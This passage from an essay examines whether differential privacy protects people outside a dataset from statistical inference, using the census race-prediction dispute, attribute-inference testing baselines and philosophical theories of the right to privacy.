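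Tschantz and colleagues make the same point with a model that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If its makers trained it with differential privacy, each participant's photograph would have almost no effect on the model. Anyone with the model could still use it to predict a participant's orientation, or that of someone who had never heard of the study. Refusing to take part would not protect her, since the model would be nearly the same without her photograph. To change it substantially, she would have to persuade many other people to refuse too.

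### Relatives in the same dataset

The 48% limit assumes that records are independent, but relatives' records are correlated. In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) worked out how much further an observer's beliefs can move when records are correlated. They use "inferential privacy" to mean the limit on how much the observer's odds can change. When records are independent, this limit equals the differential privacy limit, e^ε.

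Suppose Alice has an identical twin who also volunteers and whose record always matches hers, and the observer knows the general rates but not the twin's record. Whether Alice has the condition then changes two records in the dataset. Differential privacy allows a factor of e^ε for each, so the observer's odds can change by a factor of e^(2ε). At ε = 0.1, his estimate could rise from 46% to about 51%. For n people with identical records the factor is e^(nε), so with ten of them the estimate could reach 70%.

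Most relatives match less closely than a twin. Ghosh and Kleinberg give an exact formula for the worst case when records tend to agree. For one relative whose record matches Alice's three times out of four, the formula gives a factor of about e^0.15 instead of e^0.1, and an upper limit of about 49%. A few relatives therefore make little difference if ε is small. They matter much more at ε = 1, where the limit is already 70% for Alice alone and a twin raises it to 86%.

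For larger networks, Ghosh and Kleinberg add up how strongly everyone else's records influence each person's. If that total is at most 1 − δ for everyone, the odds can change by a factor of at most e^(2ε/δ). With a total influence of one half, that is e^(4ε). As the total approaches 1, the limit grows without bound. The mathematics is the same as that of magnets, in which a slight change in conditions can suddenly align a whole piece of metal. Likewise, a slight increase in ε can cause a sudden jump in what an observer can infer. For records that tend to agree, the worst case comes from adding Laplace noise to a sum, one of the most common methods. In a 2017 summary of the work, Ghosh and Kleinberg note that heredity and contagion usually produce correlations of this kind.

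The summary also mentions a less obvious source of correlation, the observer's ignorance of the general rates. Before the study, the retailer does not know how shopping relates to the condition, so every volunteer's record is evidence about Alice, much as a relative's would be, though far weaker. The rise from 5% to 46% comes from many such small pieces of evidence. With 10,000 records, capping each record's contribution does not limit the total much.

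Researchers disagree about whether any of this is a defect. According to Tschantz and colleagues, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala began arguing in 2011 that differential privacy hides a person's participation only if records are independent. Tschantz and colleagues reply that the definition limits the effect of changing one record, however the records are related. In their example, a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, both join a survey about a genetic disease. The survey can reveal more about Ada than she expected because Byron's record carries information about her, but her own record still has no more effect than ε allows.

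I think the reply succeeds for Ada, since Byron's record would be there whether or not she joined.

It is weaker in another case that Kifer and Machanavajjhala raised. Bob joins a social network and introduces two members, who then become friends there. Deleting Bob's record leaves their friendship in the data, although it would not exist if he had never joined. Tschantz and colleagues accept that protecting Bob arguably means counting that link as his, and suggest modelling how his joining affected everyone else's records. That requires assumptions about how people behave, which the original definition was designed to avoid.

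### "Group privacy" as a technical term

Computer scientists also use "group privacy" to mean a property of the definition. If changing one record can alter the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, then changing k records one at a time can alter it by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.6 for a household of five. For 28 people it is about 16, the same factor by which the study raises the odds that Alice has the condition. For 100 people it is about 22,000, which is too large to provide any protection.

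Dwork and Naor intend the guarantee to break down as groups grow, because they want statistics to reveal facts about large groups. The guarantee can still be useful for small groups. Jarmin and colleagues give the example of a dataset showing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one postcode have cancer. This exposes each of the ten, even if nobody can tell which record belongs to whom. At ε = 0.1, changing all ten records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7.

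Bassily and colleagues allow for a stronger version, in which the comparison removes a student's whole school from the data instead of only the student. Removing everybody would mean comparing the study with no study, which is Dalenius's test again. For 10,000 volunteers and ε = 0.1, the limit would then be e^1000, so the retailer could learn practically anything about the population from the study.

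In differential privacy, group privacy applies to any k contributors, even strangers with nothing in common, and covers only what their records add to the result. Philosophers and lawyers use the term for privacy that belongs to a group as a whole. The technical guarantee doesn't protect shoppers outside the study who buy the same mix of products as Alice. None of their records are in the data, so k is zero for them, and the study fully meets the guarantee even though it raises the estimate for each of them to 46%.

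## Should a privacy test penalise accurate predictions about people outside the dataset?

Before publishing results, a statistical office or a hospital needs to test whether they would expose anyone. One such test is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change a result. The volunteers' study can pass this test no matter how much the study reveals about Alice. A 2021 dispute over the American census was about whether such a test is good enough.

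### Predicting the race of 5.8 million voters

American law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. In 2010 the bureau protected its tables by swapping some households' records with those of similar households nearby. For the 2020 census it decided to add differentially private noise instead. In April 2021 it released a trial version for outsiders to comment on, made by adding this noise to the 2010 counts.

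Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, studied how the noise added to census data to protect privacy would affect the drawing of electoral districts, and whether it made people's race harder to predict. Voting-rights cases depend on such predictions because a party has to show that voters' choice of candidate correlates with their race, and most states' voter lists do not record race.

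The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which applies Bayes' rule to a voter's surname and census block, the smallest area for which the bureau publishes figures:

Pr(race | surname, block) = Pr(surname | race) × Pr(race | block) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose that 40% of the people on Alice's block are Black and 60% are white, and that 3 in 1,000 Black Americans and 1 in 1,000 white Americans have her surname. The chance that she is Black is then

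(0.003 × 0.4) / (0.003 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 0.6) = 0.0012 / 0.0018 ≈ 67%.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. An analyst who also has first and middle names multiplies by their frequencies in the same way.

North Carolina's voter list records race, so Kenny and colleagues could check the method on about 5.8 million voters there. They assigned each voter the most likely race and counted the errors.

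| Census data used | Last name | First and last names | First, middle and last names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 data, protected by swapping | 15.1% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Trial data with less noise (ε = 12.2) | 15.1% | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| Trial data with more noise (ε = 4.5) | 15.6% | 12.5% | 10.3% |

About 70% of the voters were white, so guessing "white" for everyone would have been wrong about 30% of the time. The method's error rate was much lower, and the noise made almost no difference to it because small changes in a block's racial makeup barely change the formula's estimate. If noise changed the Black share of Alice's block from 40% to 42%, the estimate for her would move from 67% to 68%.

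The paper's first draft concluded that the new data "may not provide universal privacy protection". Race was the most sensitive fact the census collected, and anyone with a voter list could predict it as accurately as before.

### The smoking argument

In June 2021, ten privacy researchers published a reply, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), which called the draft's reasoning "a common but serious mistake". Two of them, Dwork and Naor, had written the impossibility proof against Dalenius's definition. The reply's example is Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that he smokes can conclude that his risk is high. Researchers established the link before he was born, so they cannot have violated his privacy. According to the reply, to say that they did is "to define science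 to be a privacy attack". In this analogy, name and address correspond to smoking, and race corresponds to cancer. On this view the North Carolina result is good news, because the noise hid individual records and left the general pattern intact.

Part of the argument is that nobody used Mr S's data to find the link. That is true, and it clears the medical researchers of misusing his record. But it doesn't clear a person who later applies the link to him, because that person uses the fact that he smokes. In the Alice example, the research team published a table about 10,000 volunteers, and the retailer looked up Alice's basket in it. Someone can think the team did nothing wrong and still object to what the retailer did.

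Bun and colleagues also argue that the prediction is not about the individual, because it changes when the input changes. If Alice moved to a block where only 5% of residents are Black, the formula would put her chance of being Black at 14% instead of 67%, though her race would be the same. This shows that the predictor stores no fact about her, but its conclusion can still be about her, just as a diagnosis is about the patient even though it would change if the symptoms did.

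A rule against such inferences would prohibit every useful finding if it counted any improvement in anyone's guess as a violation, as Dalenius's does. A narrower rule might count only a confident guess about a sensitive trait, made about a named person without her knowledge, and would still allow medical research. But a census office could not apply the narrower rule when it publishes a table, because it doesn't know who will use the table, on whom, or with what other facts. A doctor could use the volunteers' results to offer Alice an early test, and a retailer could use them to raise her prices.

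The smoking argument is therefore a good reason not to count these predictions against a publication, but it gives little reason to think they are harmless. Jarmin and colleagues, most of them Census Bureau staff, take roughly this position. They accept that inferences from published data can cause harm, but say nobody should attribute that harm to the system that protects the records.

### Kenny and colleagues' answer

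In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) conceded that some of the draft's language had been too strong and that accurate prediction does not violate differential privacy. But they replied that differential privacy is only one definition of privacy, and that citizens and courts may care more about "absolute disclosure risk", the chance that someone can correctly infer a person's trait from the published data and whatever else they know.

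They measured how much census data improves the predictions. With first, middle and last names but no census data on neighbourhoods, the method was wrong about 19.0% of the North Carolina voters. Adding neighbourhood data, with the noise level the bureau finally chose (ε = 19.61), cut this to 10.2%. When the method had only last names, adding neighbourhood data cut the error rate more, from 40.9% to 15.5%, but this overstates the census's contribution. An error rate of 40.9% is worse than guessing "white" for everybody, so much of the gain came from correcting a bad starting point.

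Absolute risk is also a flawed test because it can be high even if a publication reveals nothing. Someone who guesses "white" for every voter is right about 70% of the time without seeing any table. Kenny and colleagues therefore compare the risk with and without the census data. This is Dalenius's before-and-after comparison again, and no useful publication can keep the difference small for everyone.

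They also say that differential privacy limits exactly this change in belief. That is true only if the observer already knows the general rates. In the Alice example, a study with ε = 0.1 raises the estimate ninefold, although e^0.1 is only about 1.1, because the observer learns the rates from the study. They add that at ε = 19.61 the limit is a factor of 328 million, which is too loose to offer much protection. This is a fair criticism of the bureau's setting.

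They make a stronger case that the bureau was inconsistent. To justify the noise, bureau staff had tried to reconstruct individual records from the 2010 tables. The bureau's John Abowd reported that they had correctly rebuilt the records of 46% of the population and matched 17% to named people. In 2021, when Alabama sued, he added figures on how accurately the attack inferred race from age, sex and block. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, report that Ruggles and Van Riper then got reconstructions of similar quality by assigning traits at random from national statistics. Francis later showed, in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, that assuming everyone on a block belongs to its majority race predicts race more accurately than the attack did in Abowd's figures.

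The bureau had thus counted as a breach the kind of inference that is acceptable under the smoking argument. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues make this point in a 2024 letter, *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*. They note that reconstruction is a form of statistical inference, and that the bureau's experiment did not measure disclosure as its officials now define it.

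The bureau's staff revised their analysis in 2023. They excluded everyone who belonged to the majority race of their block, and for the others they compared the attack with a random guess from the block's remaining racial mix. The attack then predicted race with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. That is far less than 17%, but it is still more than 900,000 people, and it is much better evidence that the old tables exposed the people in them.

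### Europe's inference criterion

In Europe the question has legal consequences, because data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. In a 2014 opinion on how to tell whether a dataset is anonymous, the Article 29 Working Party, a body of Europe's data protection regulators, named three risks. "Singling out" means isolating one person's records, and "linkability" means connecting two records about the same person or group. "Inference" means deducing the value of one attribute from the values of others "with significant probability".

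In *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer argue that only useless datasets could meet the inference criterion if it is read broadly. People publish data so that others can find out how one attribute relates to another. The volunteers' table is meant to let a reader deduce the condition from the shopping, so it fails, and noise heavy enough to make it pass would erase the finding. The word "significant" doesn't solve this problem, because the criterion doesn't specify whether 46% is significant. Acs and colleagues think that a rule about how much light smoking raises the risk of lung cancer is plainly acceptable, but that a fact about everyone in one building may not be, depending on how many people live there.

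They propose running the prediction twice for each person in the dataset:

1. Anonymise the whole dataset, and have a machine-learning model use the result to predict the person's sensitive attribute.
2. Remove the person's record, anonymise what is left, and predict the attribute again.
3. Compare the two sets of probabilities. If they are close, the prediction came from the population, and it is acceptable.

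Removing any one volunteer barely changes the 46% estimate, so the volunteers' study passes easily. The test is weaker than differential privacy because it covers only the learning method and the attribute someone chose to try. Acs and colleagues also accept that predictions about groups can do harm, and want an ethics committee to review each release. El Emam and Alvarez, whom they discuss, would check only for re-identification and leave inference entirely to such a committee.

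Later European guidance focuses more on people whose data went into a model. The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, treats a model as anonymous in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models if there is an insignificant likelihood of anyone extracting personal data about the people whose data trained it, or obtaining such data through queries. Under that test, a guess about somebody who was never in the training data does not count against the model.

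### Subtracting what works on non-members

Researchers who test releases now often build the smoking argument into their measurements. In an attribute-inference test, an attacker knows some facts about a person and uses the release to guess another. A high success rate means little on its own. Francis and Wagner give the example of an attacker who guesses the sex of construction workers correctly 98% of the time. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker has learned nothing about any particular worker.

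The tester therefore needs a baseline, the success rate an attacker could achieve against someone whose record was not used. The standard approach, which Francis and Wagner trace to a 2018 paper by Yeom and colleagues, is to run the same attack on members and non-members and subtract the non-members' success rate from the members'. If an attack guesses correctly for 80% of members and 78% of non-members, members' privacy loss from the release is two percentage points, and the other 78% counts as ordinary knowledge about people.

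Francis and Wagner change this procedure in two ways. They compute the baseline with the best available prediction method, trained on the original data minus the target's record, instead of reusing the attack on anonymised data. This raises the baseline, which by itself makes releases look safer. They also measure recall (the share of targets about whom the attacker makes a prediction) alongside precision (the share of those predictions that are right). An attack that fails for most people can be nearly certain for a few, and an average hides this. In one attack on data from online courses, a researcher confidently re-identified only 3 of 135 targets. In Francis and Wagner's experiments on moderately anonymised data, their measure marked more than 25% of attacks as risky that the older approach had marked as safe.

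All of these changes concern members. The subtraction is awkward for people in Alice's position, because the baseline rises as predictions about outsiders improve. If a model guesses a trait correctly for 95% of outsiders, an attack that is right about 95% of members scores zero.

In *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy*, Lu and Sridharan (2026) consider an attacker who has stolen part of a dataset, and measure privacy loss by how much a release improves his guesses about everyone else in it. Suppose he has 100 of 1,000 records, including 5 smokers, and the owner then announces that 30% of the whole dataset smokes. He can work out that 295 of the other 900 people smoke, which raises his estimate for each of them from 5% to about 33%. Differential privacy would allow the announcement, with a little noise, but Lu and Sridharan's measure counts it as a large loss. If the stolen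 records had been a fair sample, with about 30 smokers, the loss would have been close to zero.

They prove that either measure can be small while the other is large. Their own measure is closer to Dalenius's comparison, but it still covers only people in the dataset. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) starts from whether an attacker can tell that someone's record is in the data, so it also leaves Alice out.

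### What suppressing predictions could cost patients

A 2014 study gives some idea of the harm a stricter test could do. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues took a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, based on a patient's genes and other facts. They ran it in reverse to guess patients' genetic markers from their dose and background. They then tested differentially private versions of the model in simulated clinical trials. Versions with enough noise to stop the attack raised the simulated patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

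Fredrikson and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the model put patients' genetic privacy at risk. Francis and Wagner disagree because of the baseline the study used. It compared the attack with guessing from how common each genetic variant is, and found that the attack improved precision by 22%. But Fredrikson's team had also run the attack on patients whose records they had kept out of the model, and compared with that baseline, the improvement was only 3%. Since the attack worked almost as well on patients outside the dataset, nearly all of what it revealed was the general relationship between genes and dose.

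This criticism also helps to explain the simulated harm. An attack that works on people outside the dataset relies on the general relationship, so the only way to stop it is to blur that relationship, which doctors need to choose the dose. The simulated strokes and bleeds are therefore a rough estimate of the harm from penalising accurate predictions about non-members in this one case. Blurring a shop's model of its customers would usually do much less harm.

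### The case against leaving outsiders out

Han and Wang argue in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that a fact learned from other people's records can be a disclosure. If a woman wants to keep her HIV status private and someone accurately infers it from published noisy answers, they think her privacy is breached even if she isn't in the data. They count a disclosure when the rate of the condition among people like her is much higher than the overall rate and the noisy answers are likely to give an estimate close to the true rate.

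The volunteers' study meets both conditions. The rate among people with the pattern is nine times the overall rate. If the team publishes the 875 and the 400 with the noise needed for ε = 0.1, the resulting estimate has an 83% chance of falling between about 41% and 50%, within a tenth of the true 46%. With twice as many volunteers, the chance rises to about 98%, and Han and Wang prove that it approaches certainty as the group grows. Adding ten times as much noise would cut the chance from 83% to about 14%, but then a doctor could not rely on the study either. Han and Wang conclude that, for anyone who counts such inferences as violations, differential privacy cannot provide both privacy and useful data.

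The result is correct, but any method that publishes accurate counts lets people make the same inference. Switching from differential privacy to another method would therefore not help Alice unless the counts became less accurate.

Mühlhoff's *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination* criticises both differential privacy and federated learning, in which a model trains on data that stay on users' own devices. He argues that a promise of robust anonymity makes people more willing to share sensitive facts, which companies then use to train models that sort and rank everybody, including people who shared nothing. The people who share their data are often privileged and think they have "nothing to hide", while others bear the consequences. He calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists", and suspects that industry promotes differential privacy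 to protect its business models from stricter rules.

The first step of this argument is plausible, since reassuring volunteers is one purpose of the guarantee. But Mühlhoff doesn't measure how many more people share their data because of it, and he gives no direct evidence of the companies' motives. If a company would have collected the same data anyway, the guarantee protects the contributors and leaves outsiders no worse off, as the nearly identical error rates in North Carolina suggest. His complaint is therefore strongest where people can choose whether to contribute and would refuse without the guarantee. The census isn't such a case, because it is meant to include everyone.

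The US Commerce Department has since banned "noise infusion" in the census, though not to protect anyone from predictions. The ban took effect immediately on June 4, 2026, without public comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) reports that bureau leaders read the ban as covering both differential privacy and the older method of swapping. Under the order, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the preferred method is "coarsening", such as publishing figures for larger areas, and figures may be left out as a last resort.

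Publishing coarser data would limit predictions about outsiders more than the noise did. If the bureau published only that Alice's county is 10% Black, and not that her block is 40% Black, the formula would put her chance of being Black at 25% instead of 67%. Predictions about all her neighbours would shift in the same way, whether or not the bureau had their records. The change would also affect experts in voting-rights cases, who rely on the same formula to show that an electoral map dilutes minority votes.

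## Does inferring a fact about someone violate their right to privacy?

The census dispute was about what an office may publish. A published statistic reveals nothing about a particular person until somebody applies it to her, and philosophers disagree about whether doing that can violate her right to privacy. A right in this sense gives other people duties, and anyone who breaks one of them wrongs the person who holds the right. Four cases show where the theories differ:

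- **A lucky guess.** A colleague of Alice's decides, on no evidence at all, that she has the condition. She does have it and has told nobody.
- **A detective's deduction.** Sherlock Holmes chats at a party with Annabel, a famous actress who hides a rare genetic disorder, and works out from her stories that she has it.
- **Alice's 46%.** The retailer looks up Alice's basket in the volunteers' table and estimates a 46% chance that she has the condition.
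- **A doctor's warning.** A patient tells his doctor that he smokes, and she tells him that his risk of lung cancer is high.

The party scene comes from *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018). Few people would object to the doctor's inference and many would object to the retailer's, yet both combine a known fact about one person with a rate measured in other people to arrive at a probability.

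### Control, access and Thomson's objection

Control theorists hold that the right to privacy protects a person's control over information about herself. Andrei Marmor describes it as a right to a reasonable measure of control over how she presents herself to different people, so she can tell her sister about an illness and keep it from her employer. Marmor says "reasonable" because nobody can, or should, fully control what others think of her. Access theorists, as Mainz (2022) classifies them in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, often add that somebody must actually access the information.

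In Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 paper "The Right to Privacy", a neighbour invents a device that sees through walls. The people next door lose control over who can watch them at home, but Thomson thought that he violates their right only when he points the device at their house. The volunteers' table is a little like the device, because once the retailer has it, Alice has less control over what the shop can work out about her, even if nobody ever looks up her basket. A control theory that counts every such loss as a violation would therefore condemn nearly every useful finding, as Dalenius's definition of disclosure did. Marmor's word "reasonable" avoids that result, but it leaves open whether people can reasonably ask for control over a shop's inferences.

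Thomson also doubted that the right to privacy is a separate right, and thought it was a cluster of other rights, mainly rights over one's property and one's own body. Someone who uses an X-ray device to see a picture in a locked safe wrongs the owner because the owner has a right that others not look at it, and we don't need to mention privacy to explain the wrong. If Thomson is right, an inference can wrong someone only if the person making it uses something that belongs to her without permission. Holmes would then not wrong Annabel, because he uses what she told him, and the retailer would not wrong its customers, because it uses its own receipts. Thomson added that nobody violates a man's right to privacy by "simply knowing something about him", so on her view the lucky guesser doesn't violate it either.

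### Losing privacy without a violation

Annabel has still lost something at the party, because a stranger now knows what she was hiding. In *Untangling Privacy*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Skopek explains this by distinguishing losses of privacy from violations of it. A person loses privacy when someone learns something about them. Whether their privacy was also violated depends on how that someone learned it. A woman who tells a friend about her illness loses some privacy, but the friend has done nothing wrong.

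Someone can also violate a person's right to privacy without learning anything about them. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch imagines a man called Barrack who hides a camera in someone's house and never watches the footage. Barrack still seems to have violated the householder's right. Shoshana also seems to violate Linda's right by reading her diary, even though Shoshana reasons so badly that she comes away with only false beliefs.

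Skopek thinks that people who treat data mining as mainly a privacy problem have confused losing privacy with having it violated. On his view, Annabel has lost privacy to Holmes, but he has violated nothing if listening and thinking are innocent ways to find things out. The same would be true of a retailer that got its receipts and its table innocently. The distinction helps to explain how people can feel exposed although nobody has misbehaved. It doesn't settle which ways of finding things out are innocent, and philosophers disagree most about that when a person has disclosed the facts behind the inference herself.

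### When the premises are public

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app called Radar. It alerted users when public tweets by anyone they followed on Twitter suggested distress or suicidal thoughts. The app did not notify the people whose tweets it scanned. Samaritans said that privacy was "not an issue" because all the data were public. Members of the public started a petition against the app within days, and Samaritans closed it permanently nine days after launch.

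Rumbold and Wilson think that Samaritans misunderstood what the users had given up. Thomson held that a person can waive a right by accident, for instance by absent-mindedly leaving a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that people waive rights only on purpose. A driver who leaves the keys in the car has not given the car away. So when someone publishes a fact, she waives her right over that fact and anything else she meant to reveal with it, but not over conclusions she did not know others could draw.

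In Rumbold and Wilson's main example, another story about Annabel, she donates her DNA to research and agrees to post it on the internet under her own name, without realising that a geneticist could infer her disorder from it. A researcher called Brian infers it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson say that he violates her right to privacy, although she chose to publish all the data he used.

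If Annabel keeps her right over the conclusion, Holmes has a duty not to work it out. Rumbold and Wilson accept this and say they are ready to "bite the bullet". If Holmes knows that she is hiding something and makes any effort to deduce it, he infringes her right even if he never tells anyone. They soften the result in several ways:

- People have no duty to avoid conclusions they cannot help drawing. Someone who tastes a friend's bad coq au vin knows at once that the friend did not spend the summer training as a chef.
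- To infringe a right is to act against it, perhaps with good reason, and to violate it is to do so without enough justification. A police detective may be justified in uncovering a suspect's secrets.
- The duty covers only facts that one has reason to think the person would want to keep private. Rumbold and Wilson would allow researchers to detect flu from tweets, but not suicidal thoughts.

The last limit also helps protect Alice, because the retailer has good reason to think she would not want a shop investigating her health. But Rumbold and Wilson describe private information as something a person holds in confidence. Annabel knows about her disorder, while Alice may not know about hers, just as the Icelandic women with the BRCA2 mutation did not know they had it. To cover Alice, the theory would have to protect facts she would want to keep private if she knew them. That is a natural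 extension, but her actual intentions would then no longer determine what counts as private.

### Mainz's reply

Mainz defends the opposite view, which he calls the Inference Principle. It holds that someone who obtains information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, a data scientist named Tim has a neighbour, Jones, who keeps telling him about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, finds that owners of such trucks very often vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does. Jones wanted to keep his politics to himself, but Mainz thinks Tim has not wronged him, because Jones volunteered the fact about the truck and the rest was public.

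The argument adapts Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from another just distribution through just steps. If Tim obtained each premise legitimately, it is hard to see how his inference could wrong anyone. Mainz also points out that Holmes makes his inference entirely in his head. Few philosophers think that having a thought can violate anyone's rights, so Mainz says that Rumbold and Wilson have to explain why this thought does.

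Mainz has two further replies to Rumbold and Wilson. First, if consent is an act of communication, people can sometimes waive a right without meaning to, because what they communicate can differ from what they intend. Second, suppose Tim already knows how driving a truck relates to voting and cannot help inferring how Jones votes. Rumbold and Wilson's view would then seem to require Tim to look away when Jones drives home and to cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck. They could answer that this is too much to ask, but Mainz replies that if the right is important enough to restrict people's private thoughts, it should be worth some effort.

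This is a strong objection to a duty between neighbours. It is much weaker against a duty on a retailer, which chooses to draw conclusions and can avoid them by not running the software.

The argument from legitimate steps can also be questioned. Rumbold and Wilson describe Creepy, a program that collected the locations stored in a person's public photos and tweets and put them on a map, where they clustered around the person's home, workplace and usual haunts. Anyone could legitimately look at each post, so Mainz's principle implies that making the map violates no right to privacy and that any wrong must lie in what someone does with it. Rumbold and Wilson think that mapping someone's movements already wrongs that person. Readers who agree with them will have to give up the principle, since every step in making the map is legitimate.

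Mainz allows more exceptions than the principle suggests. In another of his examples, a man tells an acquaintance who is a doctor that he is on dialysis, without realising that this means his kidneys are failing. Mainz says the doctor might have obtained the fact about dialysis by deception if he had asked for it knowing what he could infer from it, and knowing that the man neither realised this nor wanted him to know. A retailer that starts a loyalty scheme to find out which customers are ill would be in much the same position.

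Mainz makes a similar concession about people who disclosed nothing. Suppose Facebook infers the politics of someone with no account from what her friends have posted. Mainz compares this to how people often guess a quiet person's politics from those of her outspoken friends. But he accepts that Facebook may have learned who her friends are by copying contact lists from their phones without her consent, which would make the inference illegitimate. In the studies of Friendster and Twitter, predictions about outsiders depended on such lists, so the principle may permit fewer of these predictions than it first seems to.

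### Does a merely probable belief count?

Holmes ends the evening certain about Annabel, whereas the retailer thinks Alice is slightly more likely to be healthy than ill. Epistemic accounts of privacy, which Martijn Blaauw and Klemens Kappel each proposed in 2013, define privacy by what others know or believe. *Don't Look* (Munch 2021) uses a version in which Alice has privacy about a fact, with respect to another person, as long as that person has no justified belief in it. Most of these philosophers also hold that nobody loses privacy through a false belief.

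This explains why Alice has lost no privacy to the colleague who made a lucky guess. His belief is true, but he has no justification for it. Annabel, however, has lost privacy to Holmes. The smoker has lost privacy about his risk, but he chose to tell his doctor that he smokes.

Alice's 46% estimate is a problem for this account. Because it is below one half, it cannot justify believing that she is ill. But the retailer can justifiably believe that a shopper without the pattern is healthy, and it will be right about 99% of such shoppers. On this account, then, healthy shoppers lose privacy to the retailer, while Alice, whom the prediction singles out, loses none.

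Munch responds by extending privacy to degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. A person's "credal privacy" shrinks as an observer becomes more confident of a truth about them, even if the observer never quite believes it. If Alice has the condition, she loses a great deal of credal privacy when the retailer's estimate that she has it rises from 5% to 46%. A healthy shopper without the pattern loses little, because the retailer's confidence that she is healthy rises only from 95% to 99%.

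Munch then argues that some statistical inferences can be as objectionable as using an X-ray device on someone's safe. He asks whether the leading explanations of why such spying is wrong also apply to inferences that establish only that something is probable. One explanation is that others may misuse what they learn. An employer who rejects anyone with an estimated risk above 40% will reject Alice just as surely as if he had stolen her medical file. Another is that people need some control over how they appear to others, and Alice loses some of that control if the employer treats her as a probable patient.

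But statistics do seem to be a different kind of evidence. *Statistical resentment* argues that even if 95% of your co-workers badmouth each other, that figure can never make it appropriate to resent a particular colleague, whereas a reliable friend's testimony can. One common explanation is that the figure would be the same if this colleague were one of the loyal 5%. Likewise, the table would give 46% for Alice's basket whether she was ill or healthy, but an X-ray image of a safe changes with what is inside.

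The difference matters a good deal for blame, because resenting someone involves believing that she did something, but it matters less for a company, which can raise prices or send leaflets based on a probability alone. Munch's argument therefore still holds, but it applies only partly to Alice's case. The comparison with an X-ray works best if the X-ray and the inference reveal the same thing about equally well, and a 46% estimate would be like an X-ray so blurred that it misled the viewer more often than not. Munch does not say how confident an observer has to be before an inference violates someone's right.

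It is also unclear whether the 475 volunteers in the table who had the pattern but not the condition lost any privacy. Munch raises the same puzzle with a gay man who, on the evidence, is almost certainly straight. Perhaps he has lost no privacy because the evidence is misleading, or perhaps he has lost some because it is true that he is probably straight given that evidence. If changes in probability count as losses, almost any published statistic makes almost everyone lose some privacy, which is Dalenius's result again. Anyone who takes this view therefore needs a separate account of which losses are wrong.

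### Can a belief wrong someone?

Thomson and Mainz assume that a belief cannot itself wrong the person it is about. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder disagree. In their best-known example, a man who has struggled with alcohol drinks nothing at a party, but someone spills wine on his sleeve. At home his wife smells it, and he can see that she thinks he has started drinking again. Her evidence is good and she has said nothing, but he has some reason to feel wronged. Mainz notes that Basu and Schroeder touch on the idea that such a belief might violate a right to privacy, and that most philosophers reject that idea.

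Munch's dissertation argues that the reasons for having privacy rights may sometimes require people to suspend judgment about others' private affairs. The argument assumes that people have some direct control over what they believe, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Munch admits that this assumption is controversial.

On Basu's approach, much depends on whether the retailer forms a belief about Alice at all. A company that records a 46% chance that she is ill and sends a leaflet may never conclude that she is. It comes closer to that conclusion when it treats her as a patient, crossing what Mühlhoff calls the prediction gap. The lucky guesser does believe that she is ill, but has no grounds for it. He may therefore be more at fault than the retailer on this approach, although most people would react the other way.

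Schneider's *Analogous Wrongs* (2024) compares privacy violations with direct discrimination, which treats people worse for an illicit reason such as race. She proposes that a belief about someone violates that person's privacy if it relies on illicit reasons. On this view, drawing a conclusion from Alice's race could violate her privacy, while a doctor's inference from smoking could be acceptable. Whether the retailer violated her privacy would depend on whether her shopping is an illicit reason for a belief about her health, and the comparison with discrimination does not settle that.

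### The retailer and the doctor

In his later paper, Munch locates the wrong in the attempt to find something out rather than in the resulting belief. He proposes that every violation of the right to privacy can be described as an inquiry, meaning that someone takes steps towards answering a question. Barrack's use of a hidden camera is an inquiry that he never finishes, and Shoshana's reading of the diary is one that goes wrong. The lucky guesser takes no steps, so he is not inquiring. A retailer that scores Alice is inquiring, whether or not its estimate is any good. But inquiry is only a necessary condition for a violation, and the doctor is inquiring too, so the account needs something else to distinguish her from the retailer.

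The accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | Lucky guess | Holmes | Alice's 46% | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson, Mainz | No violation | No violation | No violation if the retailer obtained the data legitimately | No violation |
| Marmor | No violation | Depends on how much control is reasonable | Depends on how much control is reasonable | No violation |
| Rumbold and Wilson | No violation | Infringement if he tries, knowing she hides it | Probably an infringement | No infringement if the patient wants advice |
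| Blaauw, Kappel | No loss | Loss | No loss, unless credences count | Loss, but a willing one |
| Munch, on inquiry | No violation | Possible violation | Possible violation | Needs a further reason to clear her |
| Basu | Possible wrong | Possible wrong | Possible wrong only if the retailer believes she is ill | No wrong |

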